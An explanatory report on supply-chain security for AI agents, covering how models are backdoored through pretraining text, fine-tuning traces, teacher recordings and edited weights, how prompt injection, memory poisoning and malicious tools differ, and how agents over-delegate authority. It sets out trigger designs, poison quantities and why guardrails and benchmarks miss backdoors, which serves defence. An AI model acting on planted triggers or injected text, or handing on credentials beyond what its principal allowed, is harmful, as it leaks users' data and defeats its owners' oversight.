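# Model poisoning and unauthorised delegation in the supply chains of AI agents

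## What an AI agent is built from and whose authority it uses

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which it uses to carry out multi-step tasks such as answering customers, writing software or ordering parts. Few organisations make every component themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Tools, training data and outside services come from many other firms and from volunteers. Together these sources form the agent's supply chain. To do anything of consequence, the agent also needs permission, which comes from its principal, the person or organisation it acts for.

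Each dependence brings its own security problem. In model poisoning, an attacker changes a model's training data, training environment or weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its output) to make the model behave as the attacker wants. In unauthorised delegation, an agent passes authority to another agent without the principal's permission, or passes on more than the principal permitted. A company may see the same symptom from both, such as an order that nobody wanted, but their causes and remedies have little in common.

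### Reading, deciding and acting

Besides the model, an agent has instructions from the company that runs it, tools for sending messages or searching, a memory that keeps notes between sessions, and credentials (passwords, keys or digital tokens) that give access to the systems its tools work on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" to mean the tools and the code that combines them with the model.

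The example throughout is an invented pump manufacturer whose AI purchasing agent buys bearings, seals and castings. Suppose a buyer in the purchasing department asks the agent for 2,000 bearings by the end of the month. The scaffolding assembles one text from the company's standing instructions, the buyer's request, a description of each tool and any relevant notes from memory. From this text, the model outputs a request to look up the current stock. The scaffolding runs the lookup with the company's credential, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. Later outputs may request a catalogue search, then a message to a supplier, then an order. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the same work into perception, planning, memory and execution.

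Instructions and information reach the model in the same stream of text, so a sentence on a supplier's web page can affect its output much as a sentence from the buyer does. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a tool call as a function of the tool, the arguments and the context in which it runs, which includes the credentials. The call returns an output and may also affect the outside world. The model chooses the tool and the arguments, but it has no authority of its own, so the call relies on credentials that someone else supplies.

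That person may not be watching. Staufer and colleagues list six business platforms whose agents can start in response to an event, such as a new email or a database change, and finish the task with no human involvement. The pump maker's agent could start in the same way whenever the stock of bearings runs low. It also passes part of the work to two other agents. A quotation agent run by a software firm collects prices from suppliers, and a logistics agent run by a freight company books the trucks.

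### How training shapes the model

A language model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. In pretraining, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialised for any task. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for one field or task. In reinforcement learning, developers reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones, which adjusts the weights to make the rewarded outputs more likely. A developer can also train one model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), so the stronger model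 becomes a source of training data.

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Others keep the weights and sell access over the internet. The pump maker has downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it, unlike the makers of most products in the index. The choice is still common. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a McKinsey report in which 72% of technology organisations used open-source models, and it lists customisation and lower cost among the attractions. Holding the weights gives the company control over the model but little insight into it, because developers of open-weight models often withhold the full training data, and no engineer can read a file of weights the way a programmer reads source code.

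Developers fine-tune an agent on a set of traces, which Boisvert and colleagues describe as pairing what the agent observed at each step with the action it then took. A developer can buy traces, download them from a public repository, record human workers, or record a stronger "teacher" model doing the task. If the teacher works on live websites, the owners of those websites supply part of the training data, whether or not the developer thinks of them as suppliers. The pump maker used recorded sessions of its own buyers and added traces from a data vendor.

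### The suppliers, in order of arrival

| Part | Who supplies it in the example | When it reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Authors and owners of the web pages and documents that the base model's developer collected | Before the base model's release |
| Base model | The developer that published the weights, and the repository that hosts them | At download |
| Fine-tuning data | The company's own buyers and the data vendor | During fine-tuning |
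| Tools and skills | Software firms and volunteers who publish connectors and instruction files | At installation and at every update |
| Hosted services | A catalogue search service and a freight-rate service | At every call |
| Other agents | The firms that run the quotation agent and the logistics agent | At every handover |

Most tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Under MCP, a server wraps an outside service, such as a supplier's catalogue, and publishes a description of what the service offers. The AI application contains a client that connects to the server and shows the description to the model. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents they studied supported MCP, while six supported the Agent-to-Agent protocol, a standard for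 messages between agents. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog reported that the main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month, though this figure doesn't show how many agents are in use.

A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that someone copies into a folder where the agent will find it. The folder differs from product to product. *@skills* (2026) counted 54 different project-level locations across 75 agents, so a security team trying to list what its agents have installed may have to check many folders.

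Package managers for ordinary software record which outside components an application needs and fetch them from a source the developer has chosen to trust. According to *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026), MCP has no equivalent, and each application manages its servers by its own conventions. *AgentFlow* (2026) argues that an inventory for agents should record, in addition to the components, which agent can call which tool, which tools can access which resources, and how memory carries information between them.

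After a company deploys an agent, the training data and base model stay fixed, at least until the next round of training, but the services, web pages and other agents it uses can keep changing. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI travel agent that searches for hotels near a conference. It finds a blog post that promises a corporate discount, then downloads and runs the code library that the post recommends. The blogger has become a supplier in the middle of the task, and the company could not have vetted the library in advance because nobody knew the agent would use it.

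No single party sees this whole chain. Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot cannot foresee every use of Breeze, its product for building business agents, while its customers cannot inspect the underlying model. Public documents often don't supply the missing information. Across the 30 agents, 135 of 240 entries on safety had no public information.

### One leak, four causes

Suppose the pump maker learns that its purchasing agent has been sending one bearing supplier the quotes of competing suppliers. At least four different attacks could have caused this, and security writing often fails to distinguish them.

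The model itself may be poisoned. Someone at the data vendor slipped altered traces into the set, and fine-tuning on them left a backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the model's input. Boisvert and colleagues define the result in terms of a policy π, the rule that leads from an observation o to an action. With t for the trigger,

π(o) = π†(o) if o contains t, and π(o) = π\*(o) otherwise,

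where π† is the malicious behaviour and π\* the normal one. Whenever the favoured supplier's page contains a certain harmless-looking phrase, the agent forwards the quotes. On every other page it works properly, so ordinary testing shows nothing amiss. The attacker has changed the weights, by way of the data. A published case is BadAgent, an attack that other researchers implanted through fine-tuning and that Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, include in their review of 98 sources on attacks against agents.

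A prompt injection leaves the model itself unchanged. For example, a supplier hides a sentence in its online catalogue telling any AI system that reads the page to forward the other bids, and the agent does so. Model poisoning may also involve text on a web page, which explains much of the confusion between the two attacks. However, the phrase that triggers a poisoned model need not contain any instruction, because training has already tied it to the action, and it would have no effect on a different model. An injected sentence states the action the attacker wants and may work on many models. The security foundation OWASP (2025) cites EchoLeak as a real case in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data.

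Poisoned memory lasts longer than an injection, which, as Yang and colleagues point out, normally expires with the session in which it occurs. In March the supplier sends an email, and the agent saves a note from it that this firm must receive copies of all quotes. In May, during an unrelated purchase, the scaffolding retrieves the note and the agent complies. The attacker has changed the agent's stored records, so deleting the original email will not help. The attacker may not need access to the store. Yang and colleagues describe an attack named MINJA, which plants false records purely by sending the agent ordinary-looking queries.

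With a malicious tool, the attacker changes something that the agent calls. The publisher of the catalogue connector, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, adds a few lines of code that copy every quote to an outside address. The attacker can also leave the code clean and change only the tool's description. In a case that Truong-Le and colleagues discuss, the attacker writes instructions into the description of an MCP tool, and the model takes them for requirements of the tool. Some tools are harmless when inspected and change after deployment. A study cited in *@skills* found tool-poisoning weaknesses in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, though a weakness does not show that anyone has exploited it.

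These attacks can overlap. For example, an injected sentence can put a false note into memory. Truong-Le and colleagues classify such cases by the mechanism the attack could not work without, so an attack that depends on the stored note counts as memory poisoning. Two coders independently applied their eight classes and agreed on about 79% of the 159 attack records they could compare. That agreement is adequate for sorting a literature, but an investigator should expect some incidents to fit two classes.

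### Delegation, impersonation and the confused deputy

Authority can be misused even when every component is sound. The standard terms, delegation and impersonation, come from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, a technical standard for exchanging one digital credential for another. In delegation, the acting party keeps its own identity while representing someone else. If the logistics agent books a truck by delegation, the carrier's records show that it acted on behalf of the pump maker. In impersonation, the acting party is indistinguishable from the person it represents, within the rights the credential covers. If the logistics agent books the truck with the buyer's own login, the carrier's records show that the buyer made the booking.

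Impersonation and delegation can both be legitimate, and a company can limit an impersonating credential to a short period or a single use. Impersonation removes the evidence of who acted. Delegation keeps that evidence but can still exceed what the principal allowed. Suppose the buyer has permitted the purchasing agent to give the logistics agent delivery addresses and collection times, and the purchasing agent also hands over its credential for the whole order system. No outsider has tampered with anything, but the logistics agent can now place orders without the buyer having agreed to it.

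A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone else's purpose. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

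Hardy considers having the compiler check file names but finds no rule that works, because that directory held other sensitive files and some users might have good reason to write to it. He attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to specify which to use for a given file.

The purchasing agent can make the same mistake. It can read the company's contracts because it needs them to check agreed prices, but the quotation agent cannot. If the quotation agent writes "please attach the current bearing contract so that suppliers can match its terms", the purchasing agent may well attach it. The model, memory and tools are all as they should be, and the quotation agent has only made a request. Yang and colleagues point to research on this pattern in systems of several agents, where a component with few rights uses plain language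 to trigger an action that requires many. Prompt injection, which refers to how an instruction got in, often also results in a confused deputy, the agent whose authority carried it out.

### What shaped this model, and who permitted this action?

Anyone who has to secure the purchasing agent, or certify it as secure, needs to know what shaped its model and who permitted its actions. Answering the first question means tracing whose data went into the model and who handled the weights, and testing whether a hidden behaviour has survived in them. The tools and stored notes that the model works with need the same checks. Answering the second means establishing whether an unbroken line of permission runs from the principal, through every agent that passed the work along, to the particular order or email.

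If the pump maker trained a model from scratch on data that its own staff had checked line by line, it would settle the question of origins, but the quotation agent could still ask for the contract and get it. Hardy makes the same point about the compiler. The code that handled its output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and the compiler became dangerous when someone granted it an extra permission.

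A poisoned model can cause losses even when the permissions are flawless. Suppose the buyer has authorised the agent to choose among approved suppliers, every handover stays within bounds, and each order carries a valid record of who allowed it. The model can still favour one approved supplier whenever the trigger appears, at a price slightly above the best offer. An auditor who traces the authority for each order will find nothing wrong. Narrower permissions would reduce the company's losses from this, but they would not reveal the tampering. Nor would a signature on the model file, since, as Truong-Le and colleagues note, provenance does not establish that a signed model behaves harmlessly.

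## Where a model can be poisoned and what it takes

An attacker can poison a model during any stage of training or afterwards. To influence pretraining, the attacker only has to publish text that a developer will collect, but cannot affect what the developer does with it. A vendor of fine-tuning data supplies far fewer examples, but each one has more effect on how the agent acts. Someone who publishes a model's weights, or can edit the file where a company stores them, controls the finished model.

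### Text on the open web

Developers gather more pretraining text from public websites than anyone can read. Boisvert and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration in which Carlini and colleagues bought abandoned web addresses that large data collections probably still drew on, and filled them with their own text. An attacker who does this needs no contact with the developer or access to its computers.

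Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether text planted in a model's pretraining data could make an agent run an attacker's command. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights (0.6B, 1.7B and 4B), each on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. Up to 0.1% of the tokens came from the attacker's documents, which were placed at random among the rest. All later training used clean data and turned the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The study assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the models' design or the later training. The planted command would download a script from the attacker's server and run it, so the attacker could change the script at any time without altering the model again.

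Another language model wrote the poisoned documents, covering 500 topics in each of 20 technical fields. In one design, every document imitated a conversation in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. In the other, which Hu and colleagues call declaration-based, a changelog, manual page or forum answer stated in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command. The declarations worked far better, reaching 92.7% in the most favourable setting, against 3.2% for the imitated conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a pattern of reply but leaves a false belief about the world uncorrected, though they did not test this directly. Either way, declaration-based poisoning is harder to filter out of training data, because a changelog entry looks less suspicious than a transcript of an attack.

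The experiment also compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker would not need to do anything once the model was in use. The 4B model reacted to paths that were not in its training data as readily as to those in the poisoned documents.

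The table gives the success rates for the declaration-based design at 0.1% poison, after all later training and averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Natural trigger, any of 32 attempts | Natural trigger, single attempt | Planted trigger, any of 32 attempts | Planted trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
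| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figures of 92.7% and 10.5% are the shares of requests for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a trigger such as a file path that appears every day. The single-attempt figures, which are much lower, are a better guide for a trigger that an attacker plants in one email.

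The planted trigger also worked unevenly across requests. If every attempt had the same 1.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be 1 − (1 − 0.018)³², or about 44%. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered in a minority of requests. Results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. For the 1.7B model and the natural trigger, the 32-attempt figure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, so an attacker with one chance at one developer's model could not count on the average.

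The developer would have seen almost no sign of the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On 300 ordinary command-line requests without a trigger, none of the fully trained models produced the attacker's command.

### What a poison rate amounts to

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a corpus of 100 billion tokens contains 100 million poisoned tokens. The poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens, so the attacker would have to get roughly 500,000 of them into the corpus. The lowest rate that Hu and colleagues tried on the same corpus, 0.0005%, is 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents.

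At that lowest rate, the 4B model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of requests containing the planted trigger, and in 0.07% of single attempts. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so the poisoning probably left some trace of a backdoor. But this was a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%, a difference Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. They compared the result with the most successful of their three runs at a 0.1% poisoning rate, which reached 20.0%, so the drop somewhat overstates how much less effective the attack becomes with less poison.

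The best-known result on this subject, from a 2025 study by Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, involved far fewer than 2,500 documents. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found about 250 poisoned documents could implant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not on their share of the training text. The backdoor was a denial-of-service attack that made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared.

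Making a model produce gibberish is easy because almost any nonsense will do. To run an attacker's script, an agent has to produce one exact command, in a form the computer will accept, after several further rounds of training on other things. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents for this attack, in five runs covering all three model sizes, and the models never produced the command in the later stages of training. The 250 figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many documents it takes to hijack an agent.

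Forecasts for the biggest models depend heavily on whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed percentage of the training text. Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many as Hu and colleagues used. If the percentage is fixed at 0.1%, an attacker has to get about 50 million documents of the same length into the corpus, a huge operation that would be hard to hide. If the number is fixed, 500,000 documents are still enough, even though they make up only 0.001% of the text, and the defender has a hundred times as much text to search.

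The pretraining experiments do not settle which view is right for agents. In the main runs, all three models trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, so the effects of the count and the percentage cannot be separated. In a few extra runs, each model's corpus was proportional to its size. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the planted trigger, the 32-attempt figure was 0.6% for the 0.6B model, 20.8% for the 1.7B model and 0.8% for the 4B model, which trained on 100 billion tokens. The figure rose and then fell as the corpus grew. It should have stayed roughly level if only the count mattered, and fallen throughout if only the percentage mattered. Each setting was run only once, so luck may explain much of the difference.

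### Examples in the fine-tuning set

A fine-tuning set for an agent may contain only a few thousand traces, so an attacker needs far fewer poisoned examples than for a larger training set. However, the attacker has to become a supplier, either by selling data or by contributing to a public collection that the developer downloads.

Boisvert and colleagues studied this route by acting as a dishonest data provider. They copied a normal step from a trace and added a trigger to what the agent observed, such as a web page element invisible to human visitors. Then they replaced the recorded action with one that leaked the user's information. They mixed these traces into clean data at several rates and fine-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on the mixture. Some of the resulting agents served customers of a simulated shop, and others carried out tasks on simulated websites.

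With as few as 2% of the traces poisoned, an agent leaked confidential information in over 80% of the tasks in which the trigger appeared. The clean set for the shop held 4,000 traces, so 2% is about 80 traces. Suppose the pump maker also trains on 4,000 traces, and 80 of the 1,000 from its data vendor are poisoned. An employee who read 20 of the vendor's traces at random would have roughly a four in five chance of reading at least one poisoned trace. Recognising it would be harder, because the trigger does not show on the page and the leak may look like a routine step.

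In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the data. Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned a 4B model 161 times, varying the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately. In the poisoned examples, the agent's instructions contained a date in a chosen year, and the agent did the user's task but also uploaded the user's credentials. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed it, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned, and success became common from about 1,000. They found no steady trend in success by percentage of poisoned data.

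Adding clean data therefore does not weaken the backdoor, and it can help the attacker by making the backdoor harder to notice. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also leaked credentials on ordinary requests, which would soon have exposed them. Only 7 of 27 kept the rate of these leaks to 2% or less, compared with 31 of 36 when clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones. A developer who responds to doubts about a dataset by adding good examples may be training the model to act normally until the backdoor is triggered.

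Developers watch the training loss, a measure of the model's errors that falls as training proceeds, but they cannot tell from it whether a poisoning attack has succeeded. At one setting, four runs ended with almost the same loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

The 80 traces in one experiment are hard to reconcile with the minimum of 750 examples in the other. The models and the standards of success differ, and one trace may contain many steps. The date trigger is also unusually subtle. Each poisoned conversation had a clean version that differed only in the year and the added upload, so the model had to learn to react to a few characters. An attacker who chooses a more distinctive trigger may need fewer examples. Neither figure gives developers a number of poisoned examples below which a suspicious dataset is harmless.

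### Websites where a teacher model works

A developer who buys no data can still collect poisoned traces when recording a stronger teacher model at work. In the second attack by Boisvert and colleagues, the attacker controls some of the web pages or tools that the teacher uses, and hides in them the trigger and a prompt injection with instructions to perform the malicious action. If the teacher follows the instructions, the recording pairs the trigger with that action. Training another model on the recording teaches it this connection, so an injection that would normally affect one session changes that model's weights.

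Boisvert and colleagues set the injection rate at 5% in the simulated shop and 2.3% on the simulated websites, and report that the vulnerability held for this route too. The pump maker could have the same problem if it had a stronger model browse real suppliers' catalogues and recorded the sessions. A supplier that wanted to see its competitors' quotes could plant an injection in its own catalogue before the model visited. The developer would see traces from a model it trusts, working on sites the developer chose.

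Unlike poisoning through a data vendor, this attack depends on the teacher following the injected instructions. A teacher that ignores most injections will produce few poisoned traces. A developer can also reduce the risk by recording sessions on website copies that it controls, provided the copies are clean to begin with.

### Why a poisoned agent can look like an improvement

Boisvert and colleagues report that their poisoned agents often kept or improved their performance on normal tasks. This is due to the rest of the training data, not the poison: an agent trained on 4,000 good examples of shop work and 80 bad ones will probably outperform a model without that training. Comparing it with the untuned model therefore mostly measures the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. To measure how the poison affects performance, a researcher needs a third model with the same training minus the poisoned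 examples.

Pallakonda and colleagues trained a poisoned model of this kind and compared it with untuned and cleanly tuned versions. They measured how often each version made the tool call the user wanted when the request did not contain the trigger. The untuned 4B model made the right call 57.3% of the time, the cleanly tuned one 87.7% and the poisoned one 88.0%. For an 8B model the figures were 60.4%, 87.5% and 89.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from fine-tuning, and the poison made no difference that a customer would notice. A customer who only compared the model before and after tuning would see a rise of about 30 points and might well be satisfied with the result.

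Comparing against the third model, which was cleanly tuned, also helps avoid the opposite mistake of treating an effect of ordinary tuning as a sign of tampering. On one benchmark of tool use, the poisoned 8B versions scored 6 to 8 points below the untuned model, and the cleanly tuned version fell by a similar amount.

### Weights from a supplier, or from an insider

A malicious supplier of model weights can plant a backdoor without access to the company that will use them. It trains the model on its own machines, with any data it likes, and publishes the weights. Customers who download the model also get the backdoor. However, the supplier cannot choose who downloads the model or which scaffolding they connect it to, so the backdoor has to work in systems the supplier will never see.

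Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, built poisoned models of this kind for coding agents, starting from open-weight models of 4 and 9 billion weights. The models were trained to issue a harmful command when a trigger appeared in a tool's output, such as one that deleted the user's files or opened the computer to an outsider. The training set began with about 2,400 correctly solved coding tasks. The poison rates of 25% and 50% were much higher than the 2% in the shop experiment, but the researchers calculated them against the clean tasks alone, which gives about 600 and 1,200 poisoned examples. They also gave every poisoned example an unpoisoned twin, so that the model would react to the trigger and ignore its surroundings. As shares of the whole set, the rates are roughly 17% and 25%.

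Training on either 600 or 1,200 examples produced a backdoor that worked on tasks similar to those in the training set, with success rates of 86% to 100%. In five public software projects outside the training data, average success rates were between 33% and 63% with 600 examples and between 84% and 95% with 1,200. An attacker who tested the backdoor only on familiar tasks would therefore overestimate how well it works elsewhere. The backdoor also depended on the model's written reasoning. When the researchers removed the passages in which the model acknowledged the trigger and the command, success in the outside projects fell to 1% or less. A customer who reads an agent's reasoning might therefore notice this attack.

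Fine-tuning also made the models worse at ordinary tasks, and Syros and colleagues recovered some of the lost performance with brief reinforcement learning on clean tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software faults, the 4B model fell from 42.9% to 38.1%, then recovered to 40.9%. On a lighter test of terminal work, it ended at 35.6%, above its original 31.0%, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Syros and colleagues conclude that victims would have a reason to adopt such a model. But they compare it with the model before poisoning, and the same reinforcement learning might have improved a clean model just as much. The 9B model did not fully recover on either test. When the researchers excluded tasks that timed out, it passed its original score on the terminal test but still fell slightly short on SWE-bench Verified.

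The backdoor also worked in other scaffolding, though less often. The poisoned examples came from sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where success rates were above 90%. The rates for the two models were 74% and 77% in Pi, an open-source alternative, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex, which expects commands in a different form. The supplier can also tie a backdoor to one product, so that a customer who tests the model in another sees only normal behaviour.

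The procedure needed one data-centre chip for fine-tuning and four for reinforcement learning, so a small group could carry it out. Microsoft has begun warning its customers about the danger. In *Trained to betray*, a post on the company's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and model files can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of the post's contributors also worked on *Kerkoporta*.

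Public repositories scan uploaded files, but *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that the scanners look for code that runs when someone loads the file. A backdoor in the weights stays inactive until it is triggered, so these scanners can miss it. Many customers download a compressed copy, a fine-tuned version or a blend of several models instead of the developer's original release, and each of these adds another supplier who could have altered the weights.

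Someone who can edit a finished model's file can plant a backdoor without training the model. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, did this by editing fewer than ten neurons, the network's small processing units. Each neuron in the part they edited responds to some pattern in the text so far and makes certain next tokens more likely. Many of these neurons have almost no effect in normal use. The researchers rewrote a few of them to stay inactive until the trigger appears and then make the model output the attacker's command, using about one neuron for each token. The command can be very short because it only has to fetch a longer program from the internet. An AI coding agent, Claude Code, found the central idea on its own in February 2026.

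Editing seven neurons in an 8B model, using 23 sample traces, gave a success rate of 98.8%. In a 27B model, the rate was 51.0% with 23 traces and 83.7% with about 2,400. Neither model produced the command in tests without the trigger. The edit also has to match the way the customer's scaffolding reads commands. With an unfamiliar format, the agent produced the exact action in only 40% of cases.

This attack requires access that a stranger on the internet does not have. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as ways to get that access. A dishonest employee may already have it. The pump maker would still be exposed to this attack if it trained its own model from scratch. Ordinary tests of the agent's work would probably show nothing wrong, so someone would have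 to examine the model's weights, preferably by comparing them with a trusted copy.

### From small models to frontier models

The models in these experiments had between 0.6 and 31 billion weights, and the most powerful commercial models are far larger. But Syros and colleagues chose models of 4 and 9 billion weights because customers can run them on ordinary hardware. A company in the pump maker's position may well choose a model of that size, so the results on poisoned fine-tuning data and poisoned weights apply to it fairly directly.

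The evidence on whether larger models are easier to poison is mixed. Success rose steeply with model size in the pretraining experiments. Pallakonda and colleagues got rates above 99% from both their 4B and their 8B models, which is too close to the maximum to show a trend. Syros and colleagues found no consistent difference between 4B and 9B models, and the neuron edits worked less well in the 27B model than in the 8B one. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at retaining a rare association from pretraining, but that would not make them easier to poison by every method.

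Hu and colleagues expect the danger from pretraining to be at least as great in frontier models. They are extrapolating from three models trained on the same amount of text, the largest less than seven times the size of the smallest. Frontier developers use much more text, and many also train on high-quality data between pretraining and fine-tuning, but nobody has measured how this extra training affects poison. Frontier developers' later training is also far more extensive than the study's, which ended with reinforcement learning on only 200 tasks. The experiments show that text from the open web can end up controlling what an agent does, but they do not support an estimate of how much poisoned text an attacker would need against a frontier developer.

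The kind of behaviour an attacker plants matters as well as the size of the model. Most of these attacks planted a fixed command, which is easy to define and count. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to the situation and have it last as well. Banerjee, in an essay on attacks against the integrity of AI models, separates basic backdoors from systematic bias and from "sophisticated secret loyalties". Almost all the experiments above planted basic backdoors. To make the purchasing agent quietly favour one bearing supplier, an attacker would have to teach it to weigh quotes and judge how much of a difference the buyer would overlook, which is subtler than anything the researchers tried to plant.

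## Testing a model for a backdoor and trying to remove it

A company that has downloaded a model can test it before use, monitor it in use, or train it further to try to remove anything an attacker put there. Running a standard benchmark costs the least. Screening the training data and scanning the weights take more effort, monitoring every action costs money for as long as the agent runs, and further training needs specialised chips and many good examples. The pump maker must decide which of these to pay for, and how much it can conclude if none of them finds a problem.

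### Ordinary tests

A backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger, so a good benchmark score is no evidence that it is clean, though a bad one can reveal a careless attack. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes planting backdoors in coding models of three sizes. The largest, with 30 billion weights, fixed 101 of 300 software faults before the poisoning and only 20 afterwards. A customer who compared that copy with the original developer's release would have noticed the drop.

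An attacker can repair some of this damage. In the experiments by Syros and colleagues, brief reinforcement learning restored lost performance but hardly affected the backdoor. The backdoor's success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the 4B model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the 9B model. The poisoned fine-tuning had also made the models slower. The 9B model ran out of time on 92 SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 46. Syros and colleagues suspect that the models had learned a longer style of reasoning from their teacher. Harmless fine-tuning could have the same effect, so slowness is weak evidence of tampering.

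A tester could instead try to set the backdoor off by guessing the trigger. Modern models often have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10²² five-token sequences. At a million guesses a second, trying them all would take about a billion years.

A backdoor's trigger may work only in certain scaffolding or when certain tools are available. Syros and colleagues built one version of their backdoor that also required the scaffolding to offer the model a particular tool. With the tool present, the trigger worked in 62.8% of trials for the 4B model and 95.0% for the 9B model. It never worked without the tool or in different scaffolding. The pump maker should therefore test the model in the scaffolding it will use, with the same tools, though this removes only one way for a backdoor to go undetected.

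### Screening the training data

A company can screen only the data it can see. The pump maker can check the traces from its data vendor, but not the text the developer used to train the base model. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content, on the poisoned traces from their simulated shop and websites. The table gives the share of malicious actions each model caught, followed by its false-alarm rate on clean data.

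| Guardrail model | Vendor's traces, websites | Vendor's traces, shop | Teacher's recordings, websites | Teacher's recordings, shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

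On the vendor's traces, none of the four guardrail models separated poisoned from clean data much better than chance. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean shop data because that data legitimately contains customers' addresses and card numbers. The recordings of a teacher model should have been easier to screen, since they contained the text of the prompt injection as well as the malicious action. AprielGuard caught most of the poisoned website recordings but missed nine out of ten of those from the shop. Boisvert and colleagues think the injected text may also have disabled some of the guardrail models screening it.

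Removing most of the poison may not stop the attack. Of the 1,242 poisoned website samples, AprielGuard would have left nearly 400, and the attack began to have some effect at 225. The poisoned samples had already passed two checks by another language model, which labelled each recording with a goal and rated its quality. In the shop, the guardrail with the highest detection rate would have left 158 of 200 poisoned traces. The revised version of the paper puts the threshold for the shop slightly above the 2% given in the first version. In the revised version, 80 poisoned traces produced the leak in only 1% of tasks, while 100 produced it in 97%. Because the rise is so steep, a partial clean-up could prevent nearly all the leaks or almost none, depending on how much poison the attacker supplied.

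These guardrails classify each step largely by its content, but whether an action is malicious usually depends on the task. If the purchasing agent sends a quote to an outside address, it may be doing what the buyer asked. The leaks in these experiments always went to an address the attacker had chosen, so the pump maker might find a list of every address that receives data in the vendor's traces more useful than a general guardrail. The list would not help against traces that train the agent to prefer one supplier.

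### Scanning the weights

A scanner examines the finished model and does not need the training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed at Microsoft that searches for an unknown trigger. Earlier methods often required examples that activate the backdoor, or knowledge of what it does, and a buyer has neither.

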